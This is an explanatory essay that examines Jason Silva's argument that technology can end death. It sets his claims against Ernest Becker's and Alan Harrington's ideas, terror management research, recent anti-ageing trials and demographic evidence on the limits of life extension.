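# Jason Silva on transhumanism, radical life extension and defeating death through technology

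## Jason Silva, transhumanism and the fear of death

Jason Silva is a Venezuelan-American filmmaker, television host and speaker who argues that people can and should use technology to end death. He has made this argument since at least 2009 in an essay, short films, conference talks and many interviews. He draws on the anthropologist Ernest Becker's theory that people are terrified by the knowledge that they will die, and that much of what they build and believe serves to control that terror. Silva agrees with Becker, but he thinks biotechnology, computing and artificial intelligence are advancing so fast that people will soon be able to deal with death itself instead of their fear of it.

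This puts him within transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to overcome human limits, including ageing and death. A transhumanist might care mostly about sharper memory or steadier moods and have little interest in living to 300. Radical life extension is the narrower goal of lengthening healthy human life far beyond the record of 122 years. A person who never aged could still die in a car crash, so even complete success would fall short of immortality. Silva does not keep life extension and immortality separate. In *Concrete Playground meets techno-philosopher Jason Silva* (2012), he told Marcus Costello that technology would one day produce an "immortal" being. In a New Statesman interview a year later, republished in The New Republic as *Viral video philosopher Jason Silva*, the promise was only to "cure aging".

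The singularity is a predicted point at which technological change, driven by AI, becomes so fast that it transforms human life. Silva took the idea from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did most to popularise it, in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Silva uses the word loosely. When Costello worried about shrinking attention spans, Silva answered that people would upgrade their brains with biotechnology, much as one adds memory to a computer, and called this the Singularity. Movielist's *Jason Silva*, a catalogue entry for a film he released in 2016, defines it as the arrival of superhuman intelligence, which could happen without such upgrades, just as the upgrades could happen without it.

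### From Current TV to Shots of Awe

Silva studied film and philosophy at the University of Miami. There he and Max Lugavere made an experimental film about hedonism and spirituality, which caught the attention of Current TV, Al Gore's cable network. Silva was a presenter and producer there from 2005 to 2011. He reached a much larger audience in 2013 as the host of *Brain Games*, a National Geographic series that uses illusions and small experiments to show viewers how their brains mislead them. Its first episodes that year drew 1.5 million viewers, then a record for an original series on the channel, and he stayed for five seasons. In 2017 he hosted National Geographic's *Origins*, about the inventions that made modern life.

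In May 2013 he also began *Shots of Awe*, a YouTube series of very short films in which he talks fast, apparently without a script, over music and quickly changing images. According to *Jason Silva*, a page on the site of the speaker agency GSpeakers, the series has had more than 100 million views across social platforms. The page also lists a 2024 documentary series on the search for happiness.

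Much of Jason Silva's work is paid speaking. His website lists Microsoft, Intel, Cisco, Oracle and Adobe among the companies whose events he has addressed, and in 2013 he fronted an advertising campaign for a Russian vodka. This doesn't count against his arguments, but technology companies have often paid him to be excited about technology, which is relevant when he passes quickly over the ways it might disappoint.

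Silva likes to call himself a "performance philosopher". GOOD credits the TED conference with the label, but he has said he first came across it on the website Space Collective.

### Becker's theory

Ernest Becker (1924–1974) was an American cultural anthropologist. His book *The Denial of Death* came out in 1973 and won the Pulitzer Prize two months after he died.

Becker saw human nature as split between a body, which eats, ages and rots like any other animal's, and a symbolic self, with a name, a reputation and a mind that can think about eternity. Because of this symbolic self, people know that their bodies will die. Becker thought that anyone who constantly felt the full force of this knowledge would be unable to act, so each person builds a character that keeps it out of mind. He considered this denial necessary for ordinary functioning but also a kind of falsehood, since it hides people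 from themselves.

Every society offers standards by which a member can count as a hero, in the modest sense of having mattered. A person who meets them joins something that will outlast the body. Becker's readers use the term "immortality project" for anything a person or culture builds or believes in to feel part of something that outlasts death, such as a cathedral, a family business or a revolution. *Capital as Death Denial* (Hager, 2023) describes the core of the idea as the construction of cultural symbols meant to outlast the physical body.

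Becker traced much of war, genocide and racism to the threat that contradictory immortality projects pose to each other's believers, since each project implies that followers of the other will die after all. He thought people become depressed when their project is failing and they are repeatedly reminded that they are mortal bodies. In his account, people without a convincing project may drink or occupy themselves with trivial things.

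Becker thought religion had been the strongest of these projects because it was open to anyone and promised a literal afterlife, but that modern people could no longer quite believe in it. He also thought science could never replace religion, because science cannot show what a life is ultimately for. He offered no cure, and hoped at most that people who understood their own motives might do less harm.

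Silva later builds on Becker's book, but a reader can accept all of its gloomy diagnosis without thinking that longer life would help. The diagnosis is also open to doubt. Becker drew on psychoanalysis and philosophy, chiefly the work of Otto Rank and Søren Kierkegaard, and had little experimental evidence. Psychologists later ran experiments under the name of terror management theory, mostly by reminding people of death and measuring what changes. Hager, who is sympathetic, also warns against treating a distinctly modern attitude to death as universal. Hager instead assumes that the fear is common to all societies and that the ways of managing it vary with time and place.

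### Harrington's demand

Silva takes the cure in his argument from Alan Harrington (1919–1997), an American novelist and social critic who wrote *The Revelations of Dr Modesto* (1955) and was neither a scientist nor a physician. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Harrington, Alan* classes his 1969 book *The Immortalist* as an "unfictionalized Utopia". Harrington returned to the subject in a science-fiction novel, *Paradise 1* (1977).

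*The Immortalist* opens with the sentence "Death is an imposition on the human race, and no longer acceptable," as quoted on Goodreads. Harrington then argues that society should spend the money, hire the scientists and hunt down death "like an outlaw". He wanted medicine to treat death as it had treated smallpox and polio, and he had no patience with any philosophy or religion that taught people to accept it. In a passage that Silva (2009) quotes in *Immortalism*, he specifically challenges the inevitability of death as the natural end of ageing, which does not cover deaths from accidents or murder.

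Harrington had some grounds for excitement, since surgeons had performed the first human heart transplant in December 1967. *Sit-In on Olympus*, Time's review of the book, reports that he cited transplants and artificial organs as already promising. He added more distant possibilities: freezing incurable patients until someone found a cure, rejuvenating people with shots of DNA, and growing a duplicate body from genetic instructions. Four years before Becker, he also offered a similar diagnosis. He suggested that fear of extinction lies beneath the violence and irrationality that threaten the species, and that people with unlimited time would relax and become safe from themselves. *The Immortalist* came first, so it cannot be a reply to *The Denial of Death*; Silva arranged the two as question and answer.

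Time's reviewer was amused and partly won over. He or she called the work a "protest-placard of a book" and heard both Mao and the self-help preacher Norman Vincent Peale in the prose, but thought Harrington deserved a hearing because religion was losing its hold and somebody had to say how people should face an indifferent universe. The reviewer's most telling remark was that a step-by-step argument would have to be judged on its evidence, but this book did not, because Harrington had written it as a personal obsession. Forty years later, a reviewer could have said the same about most of Silva's work.

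### Silva's works on death

In date order, the main items are these.

- January 2009, an interview. An extract in Fight Aging!'s *An Interview With Jason Silva* (2009), a post on a blog about longevity science, has Silva comparing the reprogramming of human biochemistry to the rewriting of software.
- *The Immortalists*, 2009 or 2010. In this eight-minute film Silva finds no comfort about death in religion or philosophy and turns to scientists and futurists. Matador Network sums up his position as the belief that death is an evolutionary flaw.
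- "Immortalism", 4 September 2009. This is the essay in which he sets out religion, romantic love and art as failed answers to death, and technology as the real one.
- "When Death is an Outlaw", September 2009. Silva names Becker, in this interview with the transhumanist magazine *h+*, as the thinker who best sums up the human condition.
- *Turning Into Gods*, 2010. A trailer for a feature documentary.
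- Interviews of 2012. The fullest are Costello's and Know Your Meme's *Q&A with Futurist Jason Silva* (2012), where he compares humanity to a caterpillar about to turn into a butterfly.
- "We Are The Gods Now", 30 September 2012. Silva gave this talk at the Festival of Dangerous Ideas, in the Sydney Opera House.
- "Mortality", 2013. The Daily Grail's *Mortality* describes this *Shots of Awe* video as a monologue on his disgust at the idea that everyone must die.
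- Interviews of 2013 and 2014. They include the New Statesman conversation and a half-hour filmed one, *Discussions on Futurism & Death* (2014).
- *To Be Human Is To Be Transhuman*, 2015. In two minutes, Silva (2015) argues in *To Be Human Is To Be Transhuman* that people are transhuman by definition, because they have always reinvented themselves with tools. (If so, the word no longer marks out any particular view about death.)
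- *The Road to the Singularity*, February 2016. A film of 20 minutes on biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI.
- A long interview with Stephen Dare, which appeared in February 2018.

Two of these dates need correcting. Know Your Meme dates *The Immortalists* to 2010, and the blogger who writes as Socrates posted it in May of that year, in *Jason Silva*. But Fight Aging!'s *The Goal-Oriented Immortalist* (2009) called Silva the film's director in September 2009, so he had presumably made it by then. In the interview dated 2018, also titled *Jason Silva*, he tells Dare that he left university in 2005, spent five years in Los Angeles and has since lived in New York for three and a half. That places the conversation around the start of 2014, so it records his views from several years before 2018.

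*Turning Into Gods* almost certainly never became a finished film. It had a trailer in 2010. In *Are Humans Turning Into Gods?*, an article for Gizmodo, Silva called the film a work in progress that would celebrate the reach of human intelligence, and the editor who introduced the article was "not so sure" about the optimism. Christianity Today's *Turning into Gods* reported early in 2011 that he was still working on it, and in March 2012 Know Your Meme expected a release that year. There seem to be no later reports. Silva's website lists *Brain Games*, *Origins* and his corporate clients, but not the film. There is apparently no feature-length version, which might have made a sustained argument with scientists on camera to support or qualify it.

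### How he persuades

Silva explains his method in an essay for VICE. His model is Timothy Leary, the psychologist who became the best-known advocate of LSD, and who said that Aristotle would have a talk show if he were alive. Silva updates this to a phone camera and a YouTube channel. He argues that philosophy needs to be packaged in the most watchable and shareable form of its time, and his word for the effect he wants on viewers is "epiphanize". He makes his videos dense because he thinks compressed images and ideas can reveal patterns, as time-lapse film reveals patterns in traffic that nobody notices at normal speed.

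Silva told Know Your Meme that he improvises the words first, in a state of excitement, and later adds music and pictures so that the audience can see things from inside his head. He hoped the results would be "micro-psychedelic experiences". He told Costello that he wanted the mood of a conversation about the meaning of life in a college dormitory at two in the morning. Once people feel wonder, he said, they start to want to learn.

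Silva's case depends on that last step, but he has little evidence for it. He told Dare about strangers who wept after his talks, which is evidence that the talks move people, but not that those people went on to read Becker or a paper on ageing. In *Bliss, Wonder and Awe with a Side of Baloney*, Leila Antakly (2026) describes a recent live talk in Los Angeles where several people who had nodded along told her afterwards, while queuing for a selfie, that they had no idea what the point was. Antakly still credits him with bringing writers such as Flaubert to people who would not otherwise have found them. Summer Johnson McGee, in *The Most Interesting Neuroethicist and Philosopher You've Never Met*, a post on a bioethics journal's blog, likewise thought that academics could learn from his attention to the medium.

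"I am a poet above all else," Silva told Lore Oxford (2013), in *Jason Silva*, adding that he may cite science but is not an academic. His references need checking. In the Costello interview, he credits Kurzweil with a saying about decades in which nothing happens and weeks in which decades happen, which people usually attribute to Lenin.

This makes his case hard to assess. A two-minute film can state a conclusion and make it attractive, but it has no room for a premise that somebody might dispute. The 2009 essay is therefore the main source for his argument, although long stretches of it are quotations from Harrington and Becker, and it closes with a passage that Silva says he read somewhere on the internet. The long interviews are the next most useful source. They are mostly friendly, but interviewers sometimes object, and Silva has to answer or concede the point, which he never has to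 do in a monologue. When Costello suggested that people with endless time might simply put everything off, Silva laughed and said that it was "very possible".

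## Silva's argument that technology answers the fear of death

Silva opens his 2009 essay by calling death "an abhorrent imposition" on beings who can think about their lives and want them to mean something. He argues that people, who love, dream and make things, should not have to decay and vanish. He adds that the universe has no meaning of its own and people are the only judges of value in it.

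Those two thoughts are harder to reconcile than he assumes. If people decide what has value, they can decide that something was worth having even though it ended. Silva nearly does this himself when he describes Richard Linklater's film *Before Sunrise*, in which two people fall in love over one night in a new city. He calls that night "a sampler of immortality" and regrets that it was so short, but he plainly thinks it was a good night. To conclude that death is an intolerable imposition, he needs a further premise, that only permanent things really count. He takes it from the Spanish philosopher Miguel de Unamuno, who wrote that "nothing is real that is not eternal", and offers no argument for it.

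Silva's personal motive is easier to sympathize with. He writes that death first felt real to him when, as a young child, he imagined losing someone he loved. In 2014 he said he could not accept that his parents would die. This may be the best reason he gives, and it doesn't depend on Becker's ideas, because someone who wants his mother to go on living isn't looking for a symbol.

### Three remedies and a fourth

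In the essay, Silva credits Becker with identifying three ways people stay sane in the face of death. In the religious solution, people invent a God who can grant eternal life to them and those they love. Silva thinks this made sense when lives were short and full of disease, but "God never came", and science has made the belief so hard to hold that it now adds to people's anxiety.

People who lose their faith in God then treat their lovers as gods. In this romantic solution, a couple feel outside time for a while. Then each notices that the other is an ordinary person. Sex had seemed to lift them above their bodies, but now it reminds them that they are animals that breed and die. Silva says this is why most marriages end in divorce, but he overstates how many do.

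The creative solution is to make something that outlasts its maker. Silva finds this touching, but says "ultimately it fails where it counts: you still die".

The fourth remedy, which Silva takes from Harrington and calls the immortalist solution, is to stop looking for heroism in symbols and end death itself through medical engineering. Silva expects some readers to prefer acceptance, and he dismisses the soothing words of Alan Watts, a popular writer on Eastern philosophy, as "verbal valium". As evidence that engineers could succeed, he repeats Harrington's list of past triumphs, including space travel, nuclear power and birth control. He cites no research on ageing, so the essay shows at most that ending death would be worth attempting.

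### What Becker thought the remedies were for

In *The Denial of Death*, Becker takes his account of romance and art from Otto Rank. He treats them as what modern people fall back on after losing religion, and does not present all three as equal failures. Christianity had assured even slaves that their lives mattered, because they served God and God would reward them. Lovers cannot give that assurance because they have wills of their own, they age, and they have no authority to declare that another person's life was justified. Artists face a similar difficulty, since they have to certify their own importance with work that is as earthly and impermanent as they are.

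In both cases people wanted to know that their lives counted, and they looked for the answer in something too small to provide it. Silva uses Becker's reason when he discusses romance, but replaces it with a different test, "you still die", when he gets to art. No psychology is needed to show that religion, romance and art fail this test, and a technology that ended death would pass it by definition. On Becker's test, the engineer still has to explain why someone aged 900 would feel that those years had mattered. Silva's argument depends on treating a solution to death as if it were also a solution to the fear of being insignificant.

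Becker writes that people feel agonisingly unique but know that this makes no difference in the end, because they will die just as a grasshopper does. If people no longer died, some of that despair would presumably go too, though neither Becker nor Silva estimates how much.

Silva's summary also leaves out how highly Becker rated religion, and someone who read only Silva's essay would think Becker had rejected it. "Best of all, of course, religion solves the problem of death," Becker writes, and he thinks that religion alone offers hope, because it leaves room for what people cannot know. He insists that he is not defending traditional faith and concedes that people cannot acquire a living tradition on demand. But he asks which illusion is best to live under, judges illusions by how much freedom, dignity and hope they give, and ranks Christianity, as an ideal, "perhaps even highest in some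 vital ways".

Becker also says that most people cope by trying to be good providers and solid citizens, and by earning a modest share in the life of a family or community that will outlive them. He declines to call this false or unheroic. Silva leaves it out, which makes his list look more like a series of failed answers leading up to Harrington's.

### The 2014 version

Five years later, films about the merging of people and machines, such as *Transcendence* and *Her*, prompted Silva to write a short article for The Daily Beast, *On Transhumanism and Why Technology Is Our Silicon Nervous System* (Silva, 2014). He again credits Becker with the remedies of religion, romance and creativity. He rejects religion, which promises an afterlife, because "everyone still dies", and he doubts that love saves people, adding "Or so we think." He accepts creativity, which he says includes engineering,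 science, space stations, jetliners and iPhones, and "is how we actually transform and transcend our limitations". The article does not mention Harrington or offer a fourth remedy.

The new version is tidier. In 2009 Silva had to claim that, after thousands of years of comforting illusions, people were about to do something entirely new. In the 2014 version they are continuing what they began with stone tools and language, so life extension looks like the next step in an old habit. He also no longer has a fourth item, which makes it harder to accuse him of adding a fourth illusion to the other three.

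But he loses his original reason for wanting a new remedy. The engineer who designs a jetliner dies, just as the novelist does, so by his 2009 standard the jetliner also "fails where it counts". Silva avoids this problem by talking about transcending limitations in general, but the limitation that aircraft removed was not death. He does ask readers to imagine programming their genes to extend their lives radically. That would be relevant, but it is a hope about the future, and he uses it to support a category made up largely of gadgets. The essay at least distinguished symbolic survival from actual survival, and Harrington's whole appeal rested on that distinction.

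This may not mean much, because the article was a brisk piece for an entertainment section and Silva may have been condensing his view rather than revising it. The 2009 version is still the better starting point for defending him, because it contains a claim that could turn out to be true or false.

### Becker's reply to Harrington

Silva presents Harrington as taking the step that Becker had not, but Becker had read Harrington and rejected his proposal to abolish death. Late in *The Denial of Death*, in a discussion of thinkers he regards as utopians, Becker calls Harrington's writing on the fear of death "tremendously effective" but the proposal "entirely fanciful and self-defeating".

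Becker begins with the French philosopher Condorcet, who in 1794 looked forward to a time when the human lifespan would have no fixed limit and people would die only from extraordinary accidents or very slow decay. He then quotes Jacques Choron, who wrote about death in philosophy and objected that postponing death does not remove the fear of it, because people would still be afraid of dying prematurely. Becker adds that a virus or a stupid accident would take 900 years from a person instead of 90, which would make the death ten times more absurd and therefore ten times more threatening. He concludes that people with very long lives would be more timid and superstitious than people are now. Harrington had partly anticipated this. He imagined his long-lived descendants worshipping luck, perhaps on their knees before a giant roulette wheel, because luck would be the only thing left that could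 kill them.

The arithmetic is not very convincing. If dread rose in proportion to the years at stake, a healthy woman of 20 would be many times more frightened of death than her grandmother, which seems unlikely. Becker also ignores the difference between ageing, which makes death certain within a fairly predictable period, and accidents, which are a risk. People live with many risks without thinking about them much. Condorcet's hope depended on something similar. According to First Things' *Extreme Prolongevity or the Dilemma of Vampires* (2009), he expected the fear to recede once lives were so long that nobody could count the days. Becker could reply that people tolerate risks only because they repress them, and that they would find this harder with centuries to lose, but neither side has evidence. The narrower prediction that people with more to lose would take fewer chances does seem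 right, and it is enough to undermine Harrington's picture of a relaxed and peaceful species.

Becker says his objection holds "unless one is talking about real immortality". Silva wavers between curing ageing and abolishing death altogether. Becker's objection applies in full if Silva means only a cure for ageing, but not if he means true immortality, which is far harder to defend.

Becker's second objection applies however long people live. He says that people are not motivated only by fear of death. They also want to defeat evil, to do something for generations not yet born, and to devote their lives to some higher meaning, and an endless present of "pure pleasure and peace" would give them none of this. The objection is fair against Harrington's utopia but weaker against Silva, who wants more time for love, art and curiosity. Silva could also reply that a person with 500 years can devote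 many of them to unborn generations.

Silva may well have seen the passage, because one of his essay's opening quotations, Becker's comment on the novelist André Malraux, comes from the pages immediately after it. He could have found the quotation elsewhere, but if he took it from the book, he had Becker's rejection of Harrington in front of him and did not mention it. Silva also cites the philosopher Herbert Marcuse against people who glorify death, although Becker had also criticised Marcuse a few pages earlier.

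Some of Becker's readers have drawn the same moral. In *Longevity*, a short comment on a website devoted to Becker's work, Floyd (2012) objects to an article about longer lives. He predicts that extra decades would take anxiety "to new heights" and paralyse the will. He also says that the length of a life means nothing to a creature that knows it will die, whether it gets 70 years or 150. These claims conflict, because if length makes no difference, extra decades should leave the terror where it was. Floyd advises people to accept death, even embrace it, which is not quite Becker's advice. *Book Review*, a summary of *The Denial of Death* on an online forum, praises the book for not telling readers to meditate their way to acceptance. It notes that the forum's members mostly regard such acceptance as a way of coping with something that really is bad, and Silva would agree with them.

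### Is it a fourth illusion?

In 2012 a reader asked Silva whether the singularity might be a fourth illusion, alongside religion, romance and art. He answered that even if it were, the work would be no less important. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger has made the criticism implied by the reader's question, arguing that technological immortality is a new form of the denial of death.

Becker would almost certainly have agreed. In a passage reproduced in *Becker—The Denial of Death (i)* (2023), he says that a culture's way of producing heroes is "still a mythical hero-system" whether it is religious and primitive or "secular, scientific, and civilized". At the end of his book, in lines quoted in a blogger's commentary of the same title, *The Denial of Death* (2011), he writes that science is "only one more competitor in the spectrum of roles for cosmic heroics" and that no scientist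 can program a victory over human limitation.

The essay *And Death Shall Have No Dominion* applies this to Bryan Johnson, an American technology entrepreneur who reportedly spends two million dollars a year on slowing his own ageing and leads a movement called Don't Die. It argues that Johnson's project works against death in two ways. He hopes it will keep his body alive, and meanwhile the fight gives his life a purpose. That purpose depends on death remaining undefeated, so complete success would take it away. Silva, who likes Harrington's description of immortalists as "cosmic revolutionaries", could lose his purpose in much the same way if the revolution succeeded.

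None of this shows that the project will fail. A surgeon who operates out of terror of death, or to win a place in history, can still cure the patient. If "illusion" means only that a belief helps people manage their fear, Silva is right to answer that medical research is worth doing whatever motivates the researchers. In his opening chapter, Becker asks the better question of how "empirically true" a culture's hero system is. Silva's belief has one advantage here over belief in heaven, which is that researchers can test whether a treatment slows ageing.

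Silva's argument has a problem if "illusion" means a promise that nobody will keep. His complaint against religion was that God never came. If he thinks technology can stay important even when its promise of rescue is false, he has to let believers say the same of prayer, which has consoled people and held communities together whether or not anyone was listening. Becker accepted this, which is why he could admire an illusion. But if Silva accepts it, he gives up his reason for preferring Harrington's remedy, which was that it would work.

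### Experiments on immortality and the fear of death

Terror management theorists have tried to measure how a promise of immortality affects people. They typically ask one group to write about their own death and another to write about something merely unpleasant, such as dental pain, then compare how strongly people in each group defend their values or self-esteem. The theory distinguishes two ways of calming the fear of death. In-Mind's *Death and deities* explains that "literal" immortality usually means souls, heaven or reincarnation, while "symbolic" immortality comes from lasting achievements and from belonging to a group that will endure.

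In *Literal and Symbolic Immortality* (2003), Dechesne and colleagues ran three studies in which participants read an essay arguing for or against life after death. A reminder of death made those who had read the case against it try harder to bolster their self-esteem. For instance, they were more willing to accept a flattering description of their personality as accurate. The reminder had no such effect on those who had read the case for an afterlife. *Literal vs. Symbolic Immortality*, also a set of three studies, compared the two kinds of immortality directly, using aspects of religion. In the first study, people led to think about symbolic immortality defended their religious worldview more than people led to think about literal immortality, which suggests that thinking about literal immortality left people with less need to defend that worldview.

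These results slightly support Silva's view that cathedrals and novels are substitutes for not dying. People do seem to need the substitutes less when they expect immortality, although in these studies they expected it in heaven rather than through technology.

One line of research comes closer to Silva's argument. In two studies, psychologists found that reminders of death made people with low self-esteem less hopeful about their own lives, but not people with high self-esteem. In a third, the reminders had the same effect on people with low self-esteem who had read an argument against an afterlife, but not on those who had read supposed evidence for one. In a fourth, reading an essay about medical advances that promised immortality protected hope in the same way.

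Lifshin and colleagues reported in *Mortality Salience, Religiosity, and Indefinite Life Extension* (2018) that reminders of death make people who are not very religious keener on extending life without limit. They concluded that belief in an afterlife and support for life extension can substitute for each other. This is awkward for Silva because it is what one would expect if life extension met the same psychological need as heaven, which is more or less what the reader asked in 2012.

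All of this rests on methods that other researchers have had trouble reproducing. In *Many Labs 4* (2022), Klein and colleagues repeated a classic experiment in which thinking about death increased Americans' preference for a writer who praised the United States over one who criticised it. Across 17 laboratories and 1,550 participants, they found no effect, whether or not the original researchers had advised on the design. Defenders of the theory objected that some laboratories had recruited fewer people than the plan required. Even so, because a large project did not find the basic effect, smaller studies of what strengthens or weakens it deserve only modest confidence.

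Newer work is not much closer to Silva's question. In *Awareness and Athanasia*, Scott (2019) studies the sense of deathlessness that people get from merging with a culture that will outlast them. PsyPost's *New study sheds light on the interplay between belief in an afterlife* (2021) reports on Scott's later study of how nationalism and belief in an afterlife interact.

No researcher has been able to test Silva's prediction, because nobody can yet end ageing. The experimenters could change only what participants believed, usually for a few minutes. An essay promising a cure for death can comfort readers whether or not a cure is coming, and so can an essay about heaven. The experiments measure only comfort, which is awkward for Silva because he rejected religion for offering comfort without saving anyone from death.

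## The technologies he relies on and how far they have come

Silva rejected religion because God never came, so by the same standard the technology he prefers has to arrive. He seldom gives dates and says little about how a treatment would work, leaving the detail to the researchers and companies trying to develop one. Several have begun trials in people, but none has shown that a treatment extends human life by slowing ageing.

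### Biology as software

In the 2013 interview that The New Republic republished, Silva said that biology was "about to become software". He explained that people expect change to continue in a straight line, while technology improves exponentially. He claimed that gene sequencing was advancing three times faster than Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He also said "We're going to cure aging!" and cited as evidence that Google had just started a company to do it. In 2014 he pictured devices that would patch the body's cells much as a phone receives an update.

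The best-known drug from Calico, Google's company, is fosigotifator, which dampens a stress response in cells that may also play a part in ageing. Calico and its partner AbbVie tested it against ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. According to Massachusetts General Hospital's *Sean M. Healey & AMG Center Announces Update in ALS Platform Trial* (2025), 155 patients took the main dose, 79 took a higher dose and 126 took a placebo. Calico (2025) acknowledged that the drug did not slow the disease.

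AbbVie had put $1.75 billion into its partnership with Calico by 2022. It pulled out in November 2025, by which time five of the partners' drugs had reached human trials, all for neurological disease or cancer, according to Fierce Biotech's *AbbVie to end Calico collab after 11-year run, plans layoffs*. Calico (2026) announced in June that the US Food and Drug Administration had given fosigotifator "breakthrough" status, which rests on promising early evidence, for a very rare inherited disease that destroys the brain's white matter. No regulator has approved the drug for any use.

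Most experimental drugs fail, and Calico has many early-stage projects, so it may still produce something important. But after 13 years it is treating diseases one at a time, whereas Silva had cited its mere founding as a reason to expect a cure for ageing.

Cellular reprogramming comes much closer to his metaphor. Nearly every cell in the body carries the same DNA, and chemical marks on the DNA help determine which genes are active. These marks change with age. The Harvard geneticist David Sinclair thinks ageing is largely a loss of the information they hold, and that much of this loss is reversible. If he is right, treatment might return an old cell to a younger state without repairing every part of it.

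The Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka shared a Nobel Prize in 2012 for using four genes to return adult cells to an embryo-like state. Doing this inside a working organ would be disastrous because the cells would lose their specialized functions. Sinclair's laboratory therefore used only three of the genes, and in 2020 it reported that this had restored sight in mice with damaged optic nerves.

Life Biosciences (2026), a company Sinclair co-founded, announced in June that it had given its first patient the three genes. DeepTech's *“返老还童”疗法首次用于人体！2名青光眼患者视野出现改善* (2026), a Chinese report on the trial, describes the procedure. A doctor injects a virus carrying the genes into one eye of a person with glaucoma, a disease that kills the nerve cells linking the eye to the brain. The patient then takes an antibiotic every day for eight weeks, because the genes are active only while the drug is present.

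The company presented results for three patients in October. *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* (Park, 2026) reported that the treatment appeared safe and that two of the patients had early signs of better vision. All three had received the lowest dose, and the results covered only 56 days. The results are encouraging about short-term safety, but they are weak evidence of benefit because scores on this kind of eye test vary from one sitting to the next. The gains might also fade after the antibiotic stops.

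Even if the trial succeeds, resetting cells will be very different from updating a phone, whose makers wrote its software and can usually restore it when an update goes wrong. Nobody wrote the cell's program, and cells that revert too far may become cancerous. Matt Kaeberlein, a researcher on ageing, said in Scientific American's *World-first* that "the potential for catastrophic side effects is high", which is one reason to start with the eye. The company's chief scientific officer said, "We're not looking at whole-body rejuvenation at this point in time", though she hopes to get there someday.

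### The demographic case against radical life extension

Silva said of exponential growth that "you see the data, you see it's true", but life expectancy has not followed that pattern. In a 2024 paper, *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century*, S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues found that gains in life expectancy had slowed markedly since 1990 in the United States, Hong Kong and the eight countries where people live longest. They defined radical life extension as a rise in life expectancy of about three years per decade, far less than Silva wants.

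*Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, a news article about the paper, reports that about 5 per cent of girls and 2 per cent of boys in these populations would reach 100 at current death rates, and that raising women's life expectancy from 88 to 89 would require cutting their death rate at all ages by a fifth. The gain would be so small because medicine has already prevented most early deaths. Saving a child can add 80 years to a life, but a woman of 88 who survives her heart disease is likely to die of something else quite soon. To reach a life expectancy of 110, doctors would have to eliminate most of today's major causes of death.

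Aubrey de Grey, a longtime campaigner against ageing, accepted the evidence but called the paper's title "appalling". He said the paper showed only that longevity will not rise much without a breakthrough against ageing, and gave no reason to think a breakthrough implausible. William Mair, who studies the biology of ageing, made a similar point in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024). Nobody was trying to slow ageing between 1990 and 2019, so records from those years cannot show whether it is possible. The researchers themselves wrote that their limits were not "brick walls".

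*Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, a January 2026 study, adds that the slowdown is uneven, with parts of Spain, northern Italy and Switzerland still making gains. In the 1960s many experts also thought progress was nearly over, shortly before deaths from heart disease began to fall.

The two sides disagree less than the paper's title suggests, because both think that much longer lives depend on slowing ageing itself. But the paper does undermine Silva's appeal to the trend. Sequencing became enormously cheaper in the same decades that gains in life expectancy slowed, so progress in reading genes evidently does not add years of life at anything like the same rate.

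Friend (2025), in *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It*, offers some reasons why. In the 1990s, after researchers doubled a tiny worm's lifespan by changing one gene, one specialist predicted that mammals would live twice as long within five years, and another expected even more. One of the two now says that the horizon for huge breakthroughs "has never gotten any closer". Treatments also work against each other. Removing worn-out cells reduces inflammation, but the process that retires those cells also helps to block tumours. Eric Verdin, who runs the Buck Institute for Research on Aging, agrees that technology improves exponentially but says that the biological problems get exponentially harder too.

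### What would still kill people who did not age

Suppose biologists eliminate aging and disease, so that only accidents kill people. If the yearly risk of a fatal accident stays constant at *r*, the fraction of a group still alive after *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*, which for small risks is almost exactly e^(−*rt*). Half the group is therefore still alive after about ln 2 / *r* years, or 0.693 divided by the yearly risk.

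Hixon (1988), in *Misadventure as a Cause of Death in a Long-Lived Population*, calculated this for a magazine about cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. He used a rate of 41.9 deaths per 100,000 people a year, so *r* is 0.000419 and half the population is dead after 1,654 years. That rate covers accidents and homicides among white Americans aged 40 to 44 in 1981, a group he chose because it had the lowest accident rate of any adult age group.

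The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted about 222,700 accidental deaths in the United States in 2023, or 66.5 per 100,000 people of all ages. If accidents were the only cause of death, that rate would bring the median lifespan down to 1,042 years.

| Deaths considered | Per 100,000 a year | Years until half are dead | Dead within a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents and homicides, white Americans aged 40–44, 1981 (Hixon) | 41.9 | 1,654 | 4.1% |
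| Accidents, all Americans, 2023 | 66.5 | 1,042 | 6.4% |
| Accidents and homicides, all Americans, 2023 | 73.3 | 946 | 7.1% |
| Hixon's guess for a future with far better rescue | 1 | 69,315 | 0.1% |

The 2023 figures probably overstate the risk of accidental death for people who do not age. Falls caused about 47,000 of the deaths, mostly among the old, and without falls the half-life would be about 1,320 years. Nearly half of the accidental deaths were poisonings, mainly drug overdoses, which a society could reduce without biotechnology. Hixon admitted that he had more or less guessed the rate of 1 per 100,000.

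Even if people could live for a thousand years, some would still die at 30, as they do now. Kurzweil acknowledged this when a StarTalk host suggested that people whose life expectancy rises by a year every year will live forever. He answered that a ten-year-old with many decades ahead could die the next day.

### Merging with machines

Silva often says that people have already merged with their phones. This is the weaker of two claims he makes about machines, and serious philosophers defend something like it. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there, while a woman called Inga recalls it from memory. Clark and Chalmers argued that if Inga had a belief about the address before she recalled it, Otto had one before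 he looked it up, because his notebook plays the same role as her memory. He always carries it, consults it easily and trusts its contents. They concluded that the notebook is literally part of his mind.

Critics such as Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reply that a tool can affect someone's thinking without being part of it. But if Clark and Chalmers are right, Silva's weaker claim would already be true for many people, since a phone is at least as handy as a notebook.

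In the 2013 interview in The New Republic, Silva described his phone as a kind of telepathy. He also made a stronger claim, suggesting that within 50 years people would have such devices in their brains and be "living in the Matrix". The extended mind thesis doesn't support this forecast, because it concerns what counts as part of a mind, not whether surgeons can safely wire a computer into a healthy brain. If anything, it makes the operation less attractive, since a device in a pocket would already count as part of the mind.

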